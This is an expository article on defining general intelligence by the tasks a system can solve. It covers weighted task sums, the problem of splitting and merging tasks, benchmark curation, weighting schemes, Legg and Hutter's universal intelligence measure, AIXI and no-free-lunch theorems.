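# Defining general intelligence by the tasks a system can solve

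## What task-based definitions claim

Task-based definitions measure a system's general intelligence by how many tasks it solves, how varied those tasks are, and how well it does them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use these definitions to say what would distinguish an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's, from a program that does one job. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), a survey by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, includes the short definition "doing well at a broad range of tasks". According to *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, most working definitions of AGI are also task-based and judge generality by breadth across the tasks that people can perform.

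### The common form

A few terms make it possible to compare these definitions. A task is a situation together with a rule that scores what a system does in it. "Play chess" becomes a task once someone has named the opponent, the time limit and the value of a draw. The task set is the collection of tasks that count towards the verdict. The weighting is the rule for how much each of them counts, and performance is a system's score on one task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The common form of the definitions is then a weighted sum:

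G(system) = sum over all tasks in the set of (weight of the task × performance of the system on that task)

If the weights add up to 1, G is a weighted average of the scores and also lies between 0 and 1. Few definitions of general intelligence include such a formula, but many fit it once we identify the tasks and how much each one counts.

This example uses six tasks and three invented systems. The calculator does only arithmetic and the chess engine only plays chess, both perfectly. The modest assistant can do a little of everything.

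| Task | Calculator | Chess engine | Modest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multiply | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Play chess | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plan a route | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summarise a letter | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learn a new card game | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| G with equal weights | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

If the six tasks are weighted equally, the calculator scores 0.33 and the chess engine 0.17. The assistant gets 0.5 on every task, so its overall score is also 0.5. It ranks first even though it does none of the tasks well.

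The total, G, does not distinguish capability from generality. Capability is how much a system can do in total, or how hard the tasks it can solve are. Generality is how evenly its success spreads over different tasks. Suppose an engineer puts the calculator and the chess engine into one box. The box scores 1 on three tasks and 0 on the other three, so its G is 0.5, the same as the assistant's, even though the box can solve harder tasks and the assistant's success is spread more evenly.

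A much larger box of this sort appears in *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its imaginary "Kludge AI" joins many of the best single-purpose programs and is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI says this system lacks general intelligence because it would not necessarily cope with fairly arbitrary problems or apply what it learnt in one domain to another. This is why the last row of the table is a card game with rules the system has not met before, while the other five tasks record what it can already do. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a related complaint, that a test of skill at particular tasks still measures only that skill, however many tasks the tester adds.

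### Four open choices

The formula doesn't specify which tasks are in the set, what counts as one task, how much weight each task gets, or how to score success. Whoever applies it has to make these choices, which can change how the systems rank even if the systems don't change.

If the route, the letter and the card game are removed from the list, the calculator leads with 0.67, ahead of the assistant at 0.5 and the engine at 0.33. Real definitions of AGI have been cut in similar ways. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces one such cut to the trouble robots have with folding laundry and turning doorknobs. When it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with objects, she notes, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then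 of whatever a person could do sitting at a computer. Other writers kept physical tasks. The "coffee test", which goes back to a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar American house and work out how to make coffee. A language model that drafts contracts but cannot lift a cup may therefore be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on which tasks the definition includes.

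Writing the list also requires dividing the world into separate tasks, and there is no ready-made division to use. This problem is easy to miss because a list of task names looks simple to count. Adding and multiplying, for example, could be a single task called arithmetic. The set would then have five members, and the calculator's score would drop from 0.33 to 0.2, the same as the chess engine's. One contributor to a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias said that the hard part of speaking about intelligence in general is how to collapse diverse tasks into groups of similar ones.

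The weights given to tasks can affect the ranking as much as the choice of tasks. If chess gets 0.6 and the other five tasks get 0.08 each, the engine scores 0.6, the assistant 0.5 and the calculator 0.16. (The assistant gets 0.5 under any weights that add up to 1, since it scores the same on every task.) Such a weighting would not have seemed odd in 1958, when the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They cautioned that there might be some trick that was to human chess play as the wheel is to the leg, effective but quite different in method, though they saw none in prospect. Machines have long since beaten the best human players, and hardly anyone now gives chess so much weight.

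*Extended Intelligence* (2022) treats equal weights as one more metric that the evaluator imposes. The merging of the two arithmetic tasks supports this, since it cut arithmetic's share of the total from a third to a fifth even though every task had an equal weight before and after. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) call the weighting of performance in different areas a fundamental problem. They raise it first for human testing, where different cultures emphasise different abilities, and again for machines.

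The assistant's score of 0.5 on the letter might mean that it produces a good summary half the time or that it always produces a mediocre one, and the difference matters to someone who has to rely on the summaries. A tester who wants a plain pass or fail must also set a pass mark. The assistant passes all six tasks, for a total of 1, if the mark is just below 0.5, but fails them all, for a total of 0, if the mark is just above it. The totals for the calculator and the chess engine are the same either way. Many definitions of AGI base the mark on human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

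### From the General Problem Solver to economically valuable work

The ambition is much older than the term AGI. In the late 1950s Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that separated its search method from the description of any particular problem, so that one method might solve many problems. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, counts it among several ambitious projects that never reached their declared goal. In his account, these failures contributed to widespread doubt about the whole enterprise, and mainstream researchers turned to practical problems and to single functions such as vision or planning.

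The field's founders kept the broader aim in their writing, and none of the remarks cited here lists specific tasks. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, made generality the subject of his Turing Award lecture in 1971. In 1988 he described AI as concerned with methods of achieving goals where the available information has a certain complex character, and he expected the methods to be similar whether a human, a Martian or a computer program used them. In 1976 Newell and Simon used human action as their standard, which required behaviour that suits the system's ends and the demands of its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1985 that intelligence usually means "the ability to solve hard problems".

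Legg and Hutter drew on psychology for their definition, looking for what ten definitions of human intelligence had in common. In all ten, an individual interacts with something outside itself, and intelligence is related to success at some goal there. They argued that the emphasis on learning and adaptation also implied that the individual cannot fully know its surroundings in advance, so success in a single familiar setting is not enough. They therefore settled on a definition they had already used in a shorter 2006 paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment together with a goal is a task in the sense above, and "ability to achieve" is performance. "A wide range" does not specify the task set or the weighting, so Legg and Hutter add a formula that covers all computable environments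 and gives simpler ones more weight.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early researchers, made a more down-to-earth proposal. He suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" that measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. This closely matches the common form, with jobs as the tasks, equal weight for each job, and a score of 1 for acceptable work and 0 otherwise. Nilsson later required only the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone has automated it, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI, which leaned towards this test in its essay, proposed making it concrete with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each.

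The best-known economic version is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tasks are paid work, or work that someone would pay for, and a system succeeds at a task by outperforming people. "Highly autonomous" is a separate condition, about how the system works rather than how many tasks it can do. The weighting of tasks depends on "most", which could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wages paid. These measures can easily give different results. For example, a machine might outperform people in a majority of occupations that together employ a minority of workers.

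The economic value of a task also changes as machines improve. People once earned a living by doing sums, but calculators now do them so cheaply that adding and multiplying would count for very little if tasks were weighted by today's wages. The calculator in the table would then score almost zero without having lost any ability. A definition tied to prices therefore needs a date, or a fixed list such as MIRI suggested. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, a study of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) also object that the economic version treats other kinds of work as less valuable. Caring for one's own children, for example, is hard and takes many skills but earns no wage.

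OpenAI has kept the charter's definition but now relies on it less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles the company published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had. That month, OpenAI and Microsoft also amended their contract so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depend on technological progress. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed listeners to "the AGI era" but conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that the launch materials gave no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. A good result would not have settled whether the model meets the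 charter's definition, since GDPval consists of one-off assignments and a job runs for months, but it would have been evidence about the kind of task the charter names.

### Why people want such a definition

A task-based definition needs no theory of how minds work. Other approaches tie intelligence to something specifically human, for example by requiring that a machine go through the same internal states as a brain or that its conversation be indistinguishable from a person's. Wang objects that both requirements are too centred on humans, and observes that nobody would expect an extraterrestrial to pass the Turing test. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by treating intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning. They do not have to say which capacities a system must have, and they allow for some that humans lack. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from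 Google DeepMind researchers that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss, defines AGI by capabilities rather than processes for a practical reason, which is that so little is known about the mechanisms inside many AI systems. The framework allows for revising this choice if research into those mechanisms succeeds.

The other attraction is that scores can be compared across different kinds of system. Legg and Hutter want one measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and an IQ score cannot provide it. An IQ places a person relative to a population, with the average set at 100. Machines have no natural population, some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average would shift with every advance in technology. G does not depend on a population as long as the performance scores do not refer to other systems. The chess engine's score stays at 0.17 when a fourth system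 is added to the table, which matters to people tracking progress because they need a score that changes only when the system changes. G can also be calculated for a dog or a person on the same six tasks.

The comparison holds only for people who accept the same list and weights, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that agreeing on these is partly agreeing about what is worth doing. Their example is again *Levels of AGI*, which set out to provide a common language for comparing models, but then argued that the tasks should reflect what people value beyond economic worth, even where that is harder to measure. This may well be a better list than OpenAI's, but it depends partly on a preference about values.

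Wang raises the separate question of which problems require intelligence. If only problems that nothing but a human mind can solve count, then each one a machine solves stops counting, and AI becomes whatever machines cannot do yet. If every problem counts, AI is another word for computing. Wang quotes Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who accepted this second consequence in 1995 and said that all parts of computer science are part of AI, which would make even the calculator a modest example of AI.

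## Counting tasks and the problem of trivially broad task sets

A calculator that adds any two whole numbers can solve infinitely many problems, because every sum, such as 2 + 2 or 2 + 3, fits the definition of a task. Even a calculator that accepts only numbers of up to four digits can do 100 million different additions. A machine with one narrow skill can therefore solve an enormous number of tasks. The trivial-breadth objection to counting tasks is that the total is meaningless until someone has decided what counts as one task.

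### Splitting and merging

The natural reply is that the sums are examples of a single task. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo lists the addition of two natural numbers as one task, with a generator that picks the numbers from a range, and calls "30 + 0" an easy instance of it. A tester can average a system's scores over many instances of one task, but he warns that averaging over different tasks may make no sense, since their scores may not be on a common scale. The line between task and instance therefore affects which scores a tester may combine as well as how many tasks there are. But the tester chooses the range, and arithmetic doesn't determine whether adding numbers below ten and adding numbers below a million are one task or two.

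Suppose a tester takes the six tasks in the earlier table and replaces the two arithmetic tasks with twenty: ten for adding numbers of one to ten digits, with one task for each length, and ten for multiplying them. The set now has 24 tasks. With equal weights, the calculator's total rises from 0.33 to 20/24 = 0.83, the chess engine's falls from 0.17 to 0.04, and the modest assistant's stays at 0.5, although the systems are unchanged. If the tester divides arithmetic into k tasks and leaves the other four alone, the calculator scores k/(k + 4), which the tester can bring as close to 1 as they like by increasing k.

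| Arithmetic tasks (k) | Calculator | Chess engine | Modest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 96 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Real collections of tests also contain far more tasks than distinct things to measure. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks (published test sets). They ran each model in two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and run commands), making sixteen systems. Most of the variation in scores lay along a single direction, so a system that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The researchers picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 ranked the systems much as one of those 12 did. Within a typical benchmark, three tasks nearly reproduced the ranking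 from the whole set, with an average rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks test similar abilities, and 0.75 for the more varied CyberGym.

Correlated scores don't show that the 6,627 tasks are really a few dozen. All sixteen systems are language models from three companies, and tasks whose scores rise and fall together for them may not do so for other machines. Adding the calculator to the pool would separate arithmetic from letter-writing, because it can do only the first. For these sixteen systems, a correlation shows that testing both tasks adds little information beyond testing one, which is useful to someone who pays for the tests.

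### A big list of projects

Some people would rather start from large projects than from exam questions. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a short forum post, defines horizontal generality as the ability to contribute to many different tasks. When a reader asks in the comments for something more precise, the post's author suggests imagining a big list of tasks and counting how many a thing can contribute to. The first three tasks are to invent and deploy a profitable AI system, to build a skyscraper, and to "form a cat", which includes catching mice, mating and raising kittens. On these three, a cat scores 1, a calculator 2 and a superintelligence 3.

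The calculator scores higher than the cat because it helps a little with two projects, while the cat completes one by itself. This ranking depends on how finely the list divides tasks. If catching mice, mating and raising kittens are separate entries, the cat scores 3 and the calculator still scores 2. "Contribute" is also a very weak requirement, since a pencil contributes to designing a skyscraper and probably to planning an AI company.

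The post's second measure, vertical generality, deals with part of this. It is the ability to complete tasks efficiently with little outside help, and the post measures it as the fraction of a project's cognitive subtasks that a system can perform. A calculator could do only a small part of the thinking needed to build a skyscraper. But calculating the fraction requires counting the subtasks, so the splitting problem recurs for subtasks.

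The discussion also shows how hard it is to say where a project's subtasks stop. One commenter proposed that an AI able to do all of an AI company's research would be vertically general. The author doubted it, because people would still supply its electricity and maintain its hardware. The commenter answered that a cat doesn't make its own air or food either, and conceded that what counts as part of the environment is somewhat arbitrary. They agreed on a case in which the AI pays for its power and computers by selling access to improved versions of itself. Whoever draws up the list of tasks would have to make a similar decision for every entry.

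### A whole suite as one task

Tasks can be merged as easily as they can be split, and *Extended Intelligence* argues that a whole test suite is itself one task. To compare systems, a tester picks a suite of tasks, decides how much each one counts, and holds conditions such as training data and allowed computing power constant. Each system then receives one total score. The suite is itself a situation with a rule for scoring what a system does in it, so it "defines a specific task", which is to get the highest total on this evaluation. Adding more tasks produces a different specific task. The paper applies the same reasoning to infinite sets of tasks with a mathematical weighting, including Legg and Hutter's simplicity weighting.

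*Extended Intelligence* also considers a formal rule for telling tasks apart, under which two tasks are distinct if the mathematical description of one does not reduce to that of the other. The rule fails because two theorists may describe the same task differently, and different tasks may have identical descriptions. In one number game, for example, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, this is noughts and crosses. A program could play both games from one table of moves, but a person may be good at one and bad at the other. The paper concludes that telling tasks apart also requires details of the context. By that standard, a maths exam with a calculator is a different task from the same exam without one.

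The argument is right that a total over 24 tasks is a score on one task. The suite can still be broader than chess, because a task can have very different parts, and a system that handles all of them has done something a chess engine can't. The argument does show that a high total is evidence about tasks outside the suite only if someone has checked that success carries over, and *Extended Intelligence* accepts that researchers can establish such links by experiment. Its stronger conclusion, that AGI in the strict sense is impossible, also requires that there be no neutral way to combine all tasks and contexts. The paper considers such a way implausible, but the fact that a suite is a task does not by itself rule it out.

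### Charging for changes to the system

Another way to deal with trivial breadth is to ask how much someone would have to change a system for it to do something else. For example, an observer might choose a goal for a weather vane, such as pointing into the wind as quickly as possible, and score its performance from 0 to 1. The vane doesn't have to know about the goal or want anything. It scores close to 1, so it counts as highly intelligent at that one goal. It is not generally intelligent, because anyone who wanted it to translate letters would have to build a translator and attach it.

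A measure based on this idea works as follows:

1. Score the system as it stands on every goal in every environment.
2. Make every possible modification to the system or its surroundings, from a typed instruction to a complete rebuild, and score each version on every goal again.
3. For each goal, record the best score that anyone can reach with modifications up to a given size. This makes a staircase that never goes down as the permitted size grows.
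4. Multiply the staircase by a discount that shrinks as modifications get larger, and take the area under the result.
5. Multiply that area by the weight of the goal, and add up the results for all goals.

If m stands for the size of a modification, the measure is:

G(system) = sum over all goals of (weight of the goal × area under [discount at m × best score at m])

The area under the discount curve has to be finite, or a system could earn unlimited credit by being rebuilt without limit. The curve e^(−m) has an area of 1. With this curve, a system that scores 0 on a goal before a modification of size s and 1 after it earns e^(−s) for that goal. The weather vane earns 1 for pointing into the wind because it needs no modification to do so. If turning it into a translator takes a modification of size 10, it earns about 0.00005 for translation.

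The measure also handles a case where simple counting fails. An interpreter is a program that carries out any instructions written in a programming language. With the right program it can play chess, plan routes or sort names, so counting everything people could get it to do would place it above nearly every other system. But most of the skill is in the programs. The measure treats a program as a modification and lowers the score more for longer programs. Suppose a perfect chess program takes 10,000 characters, while the modest assistant needs only a 50-character request to play at 0.5. If one unit of size is 1,000 characters, the interpreter scores e^(−10) = 0.00005 for chess and the assistant scores 0.5 × e^(−0.05) = 0.48.

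That order seems right, but it depends on the unit. If one unit is 100,000 characters, the interpreter scores e^(−0.1) = 0.90 and the assistant 0.50, which reverses the order. The measure provides no basis for choosing between the units. A designer could also game the character count by adding a command, "chess", that runs a built-in chess program, which would cut the modification to five letters. Measuring the information in the text instead of its length would not help, since a one-word command contains very little information. It is hard to find any unit for physical changes that covers a flipped switch, a new gear and a thousand hours of training. Large modifications also make it unclear which systems are being compared, since a weather vane with a computer bolted to it is mostly the computer.

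The goal weights also cause trouble. Typing two numbers into a calculator is a tiny modification, so the calculator gets nearly full marks for any sum. If twenty kinds of sum and four other goals have equal weight, it scores close to 0.83 again. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because it covers every possible modification and goal. In a practical version, testers build their systems knowing only roughly what kinds of goals to expect. For each goal, they write instructions into a text file, and the size of the file counts as the size of the modification. This rewards systems that need little help, but someone still has to choose the goals, and the average over them is a score on a fixed suite.

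### Fixed lists and shared weights

The simplest remedy is to settle the list of tasks before testing any system. Nobody can then split a task to favour a particular machine after seeing the results, although the list may still be lopsided from the start. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues raise two further objections to a standard battery of tests. The battery would have to suit every AI system and also distinguish between any two of them, which the researchers consider impossible. It would also go out of date as systems improved, and specialised systems built for the test would beat it.

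The benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used have aged in this way, with the best models already scoring above 90 per cent on 13 of the 54. The researchers responded by building Harbor-Index, a list of 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks. From a pool of 6,627 tasks, they first kept the 1,311 on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. They then narrowed these down through an automated check and several rounds of human review, with a panel choosing partly for diversity. The strongest system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex harness, solved 28 per cent. That figure is low partly because of how the tasks were selected, and a different filter on the same pool would have given a very different one. The reviewers also rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One software task, for instance, checked for log messages in a format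 that its instructions never specified, so a correct solution would fail. A long list of tasks can therefore include some that no system could fairly pass.

A less drastic repair keeps every task but makes near-duplicates share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, place tasks in a space where similar ones lie close together. They require that every task get some weight, that close neighbours get nearly equal weights, and that adding a near-copy hardly affect the weights of distant tasks. They prove that such weightings exist for ordinary Euclidean spaces. In the example, suppose all arithmetic sits at one point and the other four tasks are far from it and from each other, at equal distances. Each of the five points then gets a fifth of the weight. Twenty arithmetic tasks share roughly the fifth that a single one would get, so the calculator's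 total stays near 0.2 however finely the tester divides arithmetic.

This removes nearly all the gain from splitting a task, but it requires distances between tasks, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave users of their method to supply. If multiplication is far from addition, the calculator gets 0.33 again. Users now have to decide how far apart the two tasks are instead of whether they are one task or two. This is some improvement, because a distance can take intermediate values.

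Other researchers try to detect duplicates from the scores alone. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game between a player who picks systems and an opponent who picks tasks. A task's weight is the probability that the opponent picks it when neither player can gain by changing strategy. Exact copies of a task do not affect the result, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) values this property because it lets testers include all their data without curating it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that a guarantee for exact copies fails when the copies differ even slightly, as real tasks nearly always do. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge systems on only a few tasks, and that ignoring copies removes a way of showing that a task matters. A hospital might include fifty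 diagnosis tasks because diagnosis is most of its work. It could give diagnosis an explicit weight instead, but then it would be choosing weights by hand again.

### Sorting tasks by structure or by method

Thórisson and colleagues call for a "task theory" that would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts, build new ones from those parts, and estimate the time and energy that each requires. They compare AI with aeronautics, where an engineer can change the wind speed or runway length in a simulation and know how the change affects the aircraft. AI has no comparable account of how one task relates to another. With such a theory, researchers could compare two systems that had taken different tests, because they would know how the tests relate.

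Their outline begins with a world, which consists of variables, their possible values, and rules for how they change. A problem adds a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent, and how the agent learns of it is part of the task. In their example, a vehicle starts at position 2 and must get past position 10 within five seconds, with limited energy. The agent can read the position and control the engine's power. Changing the starting point or energy budget gives a closely related task, and adding wind, hills or friction makes the task more complex but keeps the same basic model. Tennis and football are more distantly related. Under this scheme, sums of different lengths would be variants within one family, and a tester could count families.

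Thórisson and colleagues suggest measuring how far apart two families are by comparing the number of action sequences that solve a task with the number of all possible sequences. The ratio is the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. Researchers could calculate it under various limits on time and energy to place each task in a space of physical measurements, which might supply the distances that weight-sharing needs. Whether these would be the right distances is doubtful, because a random guesser has one chance in 10,000 of opening a four-digit lock and might have the same chance of getting through a certain maze, yet the two tasks have little else in common. Mapping all the sequences is also feasible only for very small tasks, and the energy needed to type a summary of a letter has almost nothing to do with what makes the summary good. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge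 that no such theory existed and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece. Ten years later, the Harbor software gives tasks a common format, with an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution, but Shi and colleagues still had to judge how much benchmarks overlap from the scores of the models they ran.

The last repair is to count methods of solution instead of problems. One procedure for carrying digits handles every addition, so the calculator gets credit for one or two methods, and its 100 million sums add nothing to its score. This fits the intuition behind the trivial-breadth objection, but it can rank a narrower system above a more general one. MIRI's imaginary Kludge AI, a box of single-purpose programs, would get credit for every program, while a system that mastered all the same tasks by one method of learning would score 1. Hernández-Orallo notes that an agent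 may solve a task with a broad policy such as "learn from the examples" instead of one specific to the problem. Counting methods also requires looking inside the system, which task-based definitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

The tester can avoid the reversal by grouping the tasks instead, counting two problems as one task when a single short procedure solves both. The general learner then gets credit for everything it masters, and the calculator still gets very little. The procedure's length needs a limit, however, because a long enough program can contain both a chess engine and a route planner. With a generous limit, chess and route planning count as one task, and with a strict one, even adding and multiplying may count as separate tasks. Legg and Hutter's simplicity weighting does not need such a limit.

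## Weighting every possible task: universal intelligence

Universal intelligence, the measure Legg and Hutter built on their definition, includes every task a computer could run. Nobody can raise a system's score by splitting a task or adding a favourable one, because every variant is already included, with a weight that depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it. Nobody has to list the tasks by hand, but someone must choose the computer that runs the programs, and that choice can change the ranking just as a choice of tasks can.

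### Environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange of signals between a system and an environment. On each turn the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the system sends back an action. The goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the system guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a system that keeps count can find a better guess. Nobody explains the rules, so the system has to work them out from the rewards, as a dog does in training.

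The tester also needs to combine rewards received over time into one score. Suppose one system quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the quick system leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment determines how much early and late rewards count, and a system's performance there is its expected total reward.

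The set includes every such environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can represent a coin that lands heads half the time without predicting any toss. Legg and Hutter add that no law in standard physics breaks this condition, so the set should cover the real world or something very close to it.

### The formula

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a long string of random digits, the shortest program is usually about as long as the string itself. The programs run on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation when given the right program. No program for this machine may be the beginning of a longer one, which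 stops the weights from adding up to more than 1.

The universal intelligence of a system is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set

- π is the system, which Legg and Hutter call the agent.
- μ is one environment, including the goal that its rewards define.
- V(π, μ) is the system's performance there, the total reward it can expect.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment.
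- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ is the total, the system's universal intelligence.

This is the weighted sum common to task-based definitions, with infinitely many tasks. A small example might have only a switch game, a maze and a card game as environments, with shortest programs of 2, 4 and 10 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1024. A system that solves only the switch game scores 0.25. One that solves the maze and the card game scores 1/16 + 1/1024, or about 0.063, so it ranks lower even though it solves more environments.

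Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. Test-setters count 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. With the weights in Υ, a system that favours simple explanations will do better on average, even if it is sometimes wrong.

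A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that has a rich structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the system does. Its program is long, so its weight is small. They weight by complexity anyway, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including parts that don't affect the reward. Other researchers have based measures on difficulty instead.

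*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the sum, like any average over different tasks, assumes that their scores are comparable. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) places the measure within a broader account that defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. In this account, the best behaviour in an environment is one concept among many, and reward is only one way of judging the examples.

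### AIXI, the system with the highest score

The measure grew out of earlier work by Hutter on AIXI, a theoretical system that chooses its actions as follows:

1. Start with every computable environment as a hypothesis, with the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, raise the weight of hypotheses that predicted them well and lower the weight of the others.
3. Calculate how much future reward each possible course of action would bring on average over all the hypotheses, and take the first step of the best one.

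Υ averages over the same environments as AIXI, with the same starting weights, so no system can score higher than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum that runs from AGI through superintelligence. This lets the paper describe both stages without setting a threshold score for either.

AIXI cannot be built because no program can compute K in general. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable systems can come arbitrarily close to its score. One way is to store AIXI's early moves in a table, covering enough of them that later rewards hardly affect the score. The table would be absurdly large, but its size would not lower its score. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence because they care about what a system can do, not how it does it.

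Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it collects plenty of reward in one complex environment with a tiny weight and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that only keeps statistics on which action brought the most reward after each observation. They don't know where a human would rank. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and some learning algorithms might do better in other environments.

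A high score doesn't guarantee success in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. A system built for driving would be much safer, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Why equal weights do not work

An infinite set of environments can't be weighted equally, because any fixed weight above zero would make the total infinite. A finite set can, but if it covers every possible way of assigning rewards, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that all agents get the same average score.

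The theorem concerns search. Suppose there are two boxes, each containing "yes" or "no", and a searcher opens them one at a time until a "yes" turns up. The table shows how many boxes the searcher opens for each of the four ways to fill them, counting 2 when there is no "yes".

| Left box | Right box | Opening left first | Opening right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | 2 | 1 |
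| yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the four cases are equally likely, both orders do equally well. The same holds for any finite number of boxes and possible contents, even if the searcher uses what it found in earlier boxes to choose the next one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a climber who looks for the highest point by walking downhill. Averaged over all possible landscapes, this works as well as walking uphill.

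Equal weights for all cases are enough for the theorem to hold, but they aren't necessary. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint proved that all searchers tie on every measure of performance if and only if the weights are block uniform, meaning that cases containing the same answers in a different order have the same weight. In the table, only "no, yes" and "yes, no" must match. If "yes, yes" has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, opening either box first averages 1.2. But if "yes, no" has 0.4, "no, yes" has 0.1 and the other two have 0.25 each, opening the left box first averages 1.35 and opening the right box first averages 1.65.

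*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes a similar theorem for learning from examples. If every way of labelling a set of cases "yes" or "no" is equally likely, any learning algorithm will mislabel half of the unseen cases on average. The training examples don't help, because any pattern in them is as likely to fail as to hold for the unseen cases.

Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible, and others have used the theorem to argue against the idea that human intelligence is general. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't use uniform weights. Everitt and colleagues support this reply for search problems. Suppose exactly one of a million boxes contains a "yes". A program that puts it in the first box is very short, but for at least half of the positions, the program needs about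 20 bits to specify the position. The simplicity weights therefore differ between cases that would have equal weights under block uniformity, and some searchers do better than others.

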